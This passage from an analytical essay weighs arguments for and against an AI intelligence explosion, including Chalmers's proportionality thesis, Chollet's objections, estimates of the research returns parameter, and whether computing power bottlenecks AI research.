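Human intelligence could already be close to the maximum, but Chalmers finds this unlikely because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the limit. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. But the extension premise needs only a small improvement, from about human level to slightly above it, and human engineers could make that improvement without help from AI. If a company's engineers build a better model, that is evidence for extension, but not evidence that the model could build a better one in turn.

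### Is there one thing called intelligence?

All three premises assume that intelligence is a quantity that one system can have more of than another. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn are among those who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has more than one dimension, and The New Atlantis endorses his conclusion.

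Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection in detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One scoring system might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally reasonable, might give it a very different score. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it is superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and liable to make errors that few humans would make. They point out that anyone who draws a curve of exploding intelligence must first be able to rank different minds on the vertical axis.

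The amplification premise depends on one gain in intelligence being proportionate to another, so the argument requires a scale that measures the size of each gain, not just a ranking. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose three generations of machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, each ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the percentage gain falls from 100% to 50%. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree with people's intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing humans with one another and with animals, so they offer little guidance on whether one superhuman machine is twice as intelligent as another.

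Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. It also requires a connection between programming and other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Without this connection, programming ability might explode while little else changed. He thinks a link with science is more plausible than one with happiness, though excellent programmers might be able to create happy systems even if they were not happy themselves.

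This version answers much of the objection, because people can test programming ability without first agreeing on what intelligence is. It also answers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's complaint that any measure humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. The connection between abilities is still open to doubt, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one kind of task.

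Uneven ability could also start the explosion earlier. Chalmers notes that, in principle, the process could begin with a system well below human level overall, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. An AI that was superb at AI research but poor at many everyday tasks might be enough. The argument would then not need the equivalence premise, and people waiting for a machine that matched them at everything would miss the start of the explosion.

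### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

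Chollet's essay also addresses the gap in Good's argument between one person and a whole profession. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He expects civilisation to build superhuman AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people. He thinks a superhuman AI working alone would be no more able than a person working alone to design an intelligence greater than its own.

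Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute he founded. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded from it that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky replied with an example about coin flips. Someone who considers every possible sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still expect a 50% chance of heads after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule instead estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads seen and dividing by the number of flips plus two. After four heads and no tails, it gives a chance of 5/6 for another head. The rule has no advantage when averaged over all possible sequences, but it does well with any biased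 coin, and a person who can also spot repeating patterns does well in even more cases. The real world is full of regularities, so some methods are more general than others in practice, and the appeal to the theorem fails.

Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too similar for the range of human achievement to show much about what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain, for example, was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky added that, by Chollet's reasoning, no human could reach the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees have not built rockets.

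Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed what human players had learned over many generations. This shows that a machine does not always need human culture to surpass it. But Go has fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear result that the program can learn from. A designer of AI systems has to run expensive experiments, often without knowing exactly what counts as better.

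Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. He argues that human groups think much less effectively than one would expect from their size, and that machines with faster communication might do better. He also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers run at the same speed, and guesses that their progress might be only 50 times faster. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but with this guess he concedes part of Chollet's point, because the rest of the system cancels most of the gain in thinking speed.

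Some of Chollet's commentary is out of date. In 2017 he described AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", which is untrue of language models. These models also learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are not cut off from human culture. Chalmers had already answered similar objections in 2012, saying that designers can supply a body or a culture if intelligence requires one.

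Chollet's emphasis has changed too. He later created ARC, a series of puzzles that *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) presents as a measure of how well a system generalises to new tasks from a few examples. He told Fast Company Middle East that "a human is generally intelligent", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder, he observed that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 model had matched human performance on ARC, where AI systems had long done badly.

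The claim about civilisation has held up better. It gives a good reason to doubt that one isolated machine would produce an intelligence explosion, but AI need not be a single machine. A company can run thousands of copies of a system and give them the same books, tools and computers that human researchers use. The relevant comparison is then between a population of machines and a population of people. Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real, but in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet* he argues that it is typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

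### The proportionality thesis

Even many capable machines would produce an explosion only if the gains did not shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers supports the amplification premise with his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose human intelligence is 1, and the best machine that people can design has an intelligence of 1.1, 10% more than its designers. According to the thesis, the best machine it can design is therefore at least 10% better than the best that people can design, or at least 1.21. The next reaches at least 1.33, and the sequence passes 100 by the forty-ninth generation. Chalmers mentions a hundredfold increase as one possible threshold for superintelligence.

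He also describes how the sequence could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains and with a series that shrinks more slowly.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains halve: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | Gains shrink more slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
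| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| Limit | None | 1.21 | None |

When the gains halve, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above the human level. Faster machines would not raise this ceiling, because it holds even for the infinite number of generations in a speed explosion. The last column has no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase takes about 60 billion billion generations. Neither column produces an explosion, even though every machine in both is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires.

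McDermott made the same point in 2012, that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument already rules this out, because he defines the sequence so that each machine exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. This definition keeps the argument valid, but it does not show that such a sequence is possible.

A fairly small departure from proportionality is enough to stop the process. If design ability rises only with the square root of intelligence, a machine that is 10% more intelligent is about 4.9% better at design. The gains are then 10%, 4.9%, 2.4% and so on, almost the same as in the halving series, and intelligence levels off at 1.21. More generally, let design ability rise with intelligence to the power *p*, where *p* is below 1, and let *s* be the intelligence of the first machine. The ceiling is then

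s^(1/(1 − p)).

If the first machine is at 1.1, the ceiling is 2.6 when *p* is 0.9 and 117 when *p* is 0.98. Reaching a hundredfold increase from that start therefore requires almost exact proportionality. With a larger first step, the argument can tolerate a much lower *p*. If people could build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves, the ceiling for a *p* of 0.9 would be 1,024.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, parodied Good's reasoning in a way that shows it is not enough by itself. If people taught a "superteacher" to teach better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human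 brain would eventually limit the gains. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different. One difference is that AI designers can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, which teachers cannot do.

Chalmers argues that even if the gains do shrink, a modest increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In 2012 he imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thought this being would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice. He may be right about its power, but some problems, as in Vinge's example of the sped-up dog, may need a better mind and not just more thinking time.

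### One example, from the start of computing

Chalmers offers very little evidence when he argues directly for proportionality. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related abilities to bring breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%, because relatively small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He gives the example of Turing, who he thinks differed only slightly from an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.

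In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that one observation cannot support a claim about a long series of generations. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held at some moment in the history of computing, but they deny that it would keep holding as machines became far more intelligent. The moment Chalmers chose is also unusually favourable, because Turing worked at the beginning, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into bottlenecks.

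Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. The thesis connects a designer's intelligence to the ability to make intelligent systems, but the example begins with Turing's design ability. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet much less able to design a computer.

Chalmers could make the argument about design ability instead of intelligence, as his other version of it allows. Thorstad replies that the Turing example then fails for two reasons. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so they cannot show design ability growing as it passes from one generation to the next. It is also not obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. Inventing a computer when other people could not looks like good evidence that he was far better.

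These criticisms succeed against the example, but Chalmers needs a weaker thesis than Thorstad sometimes implies. Chalmers says it would be enough if the thesis held for one type of system over a limited number of generations. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase would still take 49 generations, and Turing's case is evidence about one at most.

The evolution of the human brain might supply more evidence. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argues that because human ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, the benefit of extra brain tissue must have been increasing. But natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and nobody was designing minds. Like the Turing example, this evidence is weakened by concerning a different ability from the one in the thesis.

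Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on proportionality, because he thought the whole argument might depend on it. Thorstad's 2024 reply did concentrate on it, but like Chalmers's paper, it relied on examples other than machines designing AI. AI systems now write and test software for building other AI systems, so researchers can begin to measure whether better systems are proportionately better designers.

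## Whether research on AI gets harder faster than AI gets better

Each time a machine designs a better machine, the next designer is more capable but faces harder problems, because earlier designers have already solved the easy ones. An intelligence explosion requires the designers to improve faster than the problems get harder. Economists have long studied how quickly research gets harder, and since 2024 several groups have tried to estimate how the two rates compare in AI research.

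### Falling research productivity

Research productivity is the progress made with a fixed amount of research effort. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on farm research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

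Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that each doubling of transistor counts took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The counts kept doubling on schedule only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers. He allows one partial exception, which is that human researchers have to master a growing body of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are much better at this. But AI research has already used up some of its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions two: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance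 between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

Once machines do the research, whether progress slows depends on how much they improve as well as on how far research productivity falls. Moore's law is a poor example for a sceptic on this point. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. If the chip designers had been programs running on those chips, and their number had grown in line with the transistors, there would have been three million times as many designers for work that was eighteen times as hard, and progress would have sped up enormously. This is only a thought experiment, since real chip research also needs factories and experiments, but it shows that the eighteen-fold fall is not enough to conclude that progress would slow.

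### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom turned this contest into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. If a machine does its own design work, optimisation power should rise with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, though possibly at a modest rate.

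Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance, the effort needed to gain the next unit of intelligence, is inversely proportional to intelligence, so a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort. Intelligence then grows hyperbolically, with e = 1, which is why it reaches infinity in 18 months in his model.

Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law. He supposes that roughly constant design effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit of capacity halves each time.

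Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, as Bloom's eighteen-fold figure shows, and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. The first objection refutes Bostrom's premise but doesn't establish this conclusion. A doubling in 2014 took eighteen times as much research as one in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors, so the research needed per extra transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell steeply, though not quite as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his second objection, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

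Bostrom also gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first working brain emulation would probably leave room for easy improvements, and a machine could absorb the Library of Congress and run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three would help but sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it has "only taken us so far". Bostrom adds that one software insight might be all that is missing. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Thorstad is right on these points, because none of Bostrom's scenarios shows how large the gains would be or how quickly they would run out.

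### Does performance keep up with computing power?

Thorstad bases his second objection on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially, but performance rose only in a straight line. Thorstad also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would believe.

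These results depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which a fixed gap in points represents fixed odds of winning. A player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating the same opponent, so the steady rise in Elo ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown intelligence to grow in proportion to computing power, but the survey doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly either, because no one knows which scale is right for intelligence. Chalmers's proportionality thesis also depends on the choice of scale.

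Most recent work avoids the need for a scale of intelligence by measuring software efficiency, which is based on how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new version does the same work with half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many copies. But the number of copies can grow without the AI becoming more intelligent.

### The returns parameter

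Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this question with a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the example, the amount of hardware is fixed, and at first it can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

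Suppose each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last. The next doubling then requires six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that requires 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every doubling is then a quarter shorter than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

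The returns parameter, r, measures this as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

This definition leads to a formula for the time each doubling takes:

1. To double efficiency once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
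2. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, each doubling in efficiency also doubles the workforce.
3. The time for each doubling is therefore 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1 − r)/r), times the time for the one before.

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

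| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | about 38 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 10 days | about 21 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 3 days | about 16 months |

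Research productivity falls in every row of the table. Even when r is 3, each doubling takes 26% more research than the last. Sceptics therefore need to show that r is below 1, not just that good ideas get harder to find. But defenders need an accurate estimate of r, because a value of 0.7 gives about 27 years and a value of 1.2 gives about three.

The value of r can't stay above 1 forever, because what software can do on fixed hardware must have some limit, and r has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should be only slightly above human level, but nobody knows how far above human level it is.

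Researchers estimate r with an equation from growth economics, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ.

A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. β describes how quickly the problems get harder, and λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The returns parameter, r, is λ/β. When AI does the research, effort grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. The table assumes that λ is 1. With other values, r still determines whether progress accelerates, but β and λ together determine how fast.

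### What the estimates show

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software and for the whole US economy. The last column of the next table gives a much simpler estimate, the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort.

| Field | Main estimate of r | Uncertainty | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
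| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

The uncertainty column gives a 90% range for the first four fields. Only the range for programs that solve logic problems lies entirely above 1, and those programs have little to do with today's AI. Both AI fields have central estimates above 1, but their ranges extend well below 1.

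The estimates for these four fields also rest on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. They had much better data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For Stockfish, the simple ratio was almost three times the better estimate, which was below 1. This gives reason to doubt the first two rows, where the main estimates are very close to the simple ratios. But chess programs are not language models, and the number of tests may be a poor measure of the thought that went into them.

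The figures for US productivity seem to count against an explosion, but they are unreliable too. Bloom and his colleagues had estimated r at about 0.32 from the same data. Erdil and colleagues found that these data could not even rule out the possibility that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Both rose steadily for decades, so it is very hard to tell whether one caused the other.

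Forethought adjusted the same estimates upwards. It argued that they leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, which might double r, and new abilities, which might double it again. Its best guess was that r is currently between about 1 and 4. But the historical data come from a time when researchers had more computing power every year, so for fixed hardware Forethought lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, with 1 well inside it.

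By comparison, the report puts r at about 7 historically for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though it warns that both may be too high. Bloom's figures for Moore's law also give about 5. The research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year on the same logarithmic basis. Moore's law therefore has a high r even though it is the best-known example of falling research productivity.

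Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and were highest for language models. Ho and Whitfill did not trust these figures much. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from work on computer vision.

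They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. With their growth figures for each, and two-thirds of the weight given to computing, r is about 0.96. This method ignores research outside the company, such as academic work, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate. All of these figures assume that AI researchers would not run short of computing power for experiments, and a simple correction for that would cut them by two-thirds, to below 1.

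Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on the range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

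That result requires either a high r or a fast start. If the first doubling takes six months, then by the formula above a tenfold speed-up would take about 19 months with an r of 1.9, but more than four years with an r of 1.2. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited and the models are simplified. They also take the earlier estimates from Ho and Whitfill, so their work doesn't independently support those estimates.

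Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or hardware. They measure AI's abilities with an index of many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would accelerate in this way only if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They also point out, against Good, that even fully automated research would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

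### Are copies as good as colleagues?

The table of doubling times assumes that two copies of an AI do twice as much research as one. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make a similar assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), a reply to Thorstad and other critics. A reader of the draft objected that every new human researcher brings different training and ideas, while every copy of an AI is the same. The reader also doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce research ideas five times as good as one copy would.

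Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that hires more engineers has to choose from a limited pool of talent, so each new hire is likely to be worse than the last, whereas a company that copies Ava gets the same excellent engineer every time. The copies start with the same knowledge but can study different subjects and work on different problems. The reader accepted that a few copies might be as useful as Kirk-Giannini thought, but said that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", because they would all have the same blind spots.

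If r is 1.44, the estimate for computer vision, then by the formula progress accelerates only if doubling the number of copies is worth at least 62% more human researchers. A moderate loss of variety would not prevent acceleration, but a severe one would. Companies could limit the loss by running several different models or training copies in different ways. No one has measured how quickly extra copies lose their value over the enormous range that an explosion would involve.

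Better AI could also be more useful than a larger number of copies. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world. One researcher twice as capable might achieve more than two ordinary ones, which would raise the effective value of r. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than software efficiency, which would lower r. Ho and Whitfill do not know which effect is larger.

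*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models improvements in AI's efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same hardware do more AI research, while greater capability lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Even an enormous number of AI copies therefore cannot make up for slow progress on the tasks that still require people.

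The same reader found mistakes in the figures that the draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* quoted from Erdil and colleagues. The draft gave the lower end of the range for computer vision as 0.082 instead of 0.82, which made the estimate look far less certain than it was. For linear programming, it gave the simple ratio, 1.51, instead of the main estimate, 1.08. Kirk-Giannini explained that he had meant to use the simple ratios throughout. In that case, the mistake was in the figure for reinforcement learning, which should have been 1.66 instead of 1.58. He prefers the simple ratios because they depend less on the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the opposite, and the chess result supports them.

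### Weak and strong versions

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version, which Thorstad attacks, is that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. The weak version is only that progress will be rapid once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes a similar position. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

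Thorstad rejects this defence. In a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he says that until very recently everyone agreed that a singularity involved accelerating growth and a break in history. He calls the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accuses its supporters of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said before. He is right that Good, Bostrom and Solomonoff all argued for something much stronger, but that does not refute the weaker claim, which can still be true and important.

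The weak version can hold even if research gets harder faster than AI gets better. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress keeps slowing, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Forethought estimates very roughly that the best AI systems now improve by a similar amount each year, but part of that improvement comes from better and more plentiful hardware. In the example, all of it would come from software, and it would start from AI that could already do all the research.

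The implications of the weak version therefore depend heavily on how fast progress is when automation is complete. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumes that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate. It also assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. Together, these assumptions give about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten.

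These odds depend on the model's assumptions, including the 60% chance of acceleration. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it is. The reader said that half the inputs to one important estimate came from guesses by five employees of AI companies.

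## Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Most estimates of r assume that AI researchers never have to wait for an experiment to finish, a part to arrive or a regulator to decide. Real research involves a lot of this waiting, and a cleverer researcher may wait just as long as anyone else. A single step that nobody can speed up, called a bottleneck, is enough to limit the speed of a whole process.

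### The arithmetic of one slow step

Suppose a job takes ten days. A machine then makes nine days of the work instantaneous but cannot shorten the tenth. The job now takes one day, so it runs only ten times faster, and further improvements to the other nine-tenths make no difference. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

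| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 10 times faster | If it runs 1,000 times faster | If it becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad uses the nine-tenths example, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck could slow self-improvement. The arithmetic is right, but it still allows a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. The formula also treats the slow step as fixed, whereas people trying to speed up a process usually work on the slow step first. A bottleneck's effect therefore depends on how large the slow step is and how far ingenuity can shrink it.

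### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers would have to queue for the same machines.

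Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a standard economic formula. The pace of progress, Y, depends on computing power, K, and research labour, L:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists often convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, which means ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If K and L both equal 1 today, and L grows without limit while K stays fixed, L^ρ approaches zero and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

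| Elasticity of substitution, σ | ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and machinery at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make the research only about six times faster.

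Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher limit. Economists typically estimate σ from data in which labour per machine varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or millions. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments.

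A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that more efficient software does not let the world run more of them. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that the number of near-frontier experiments does not strictly limit progress. But the number of researchers also grew rapidly in those years, which may have made up for having fewer of these experiments.

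Forethought guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited computing power would barely slow progress until AI systems were doing about 100,000 times as much research work as people do. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that, within a year, better software alone would achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They examined how the mix of computing power and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The firms bought far more computing power per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. On that estimate, researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power. But the largest models also grew, so each experiment close to their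 size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The difference between these results matters because, if σ is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their data are too weak to settle the matter. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The first result is also fragile, since it fell from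 2.58 to 0.89 when computing power was priced differently.

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments show what works in large models. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve the methods for doing this. They conclude that the evidence on computing power is mixed.

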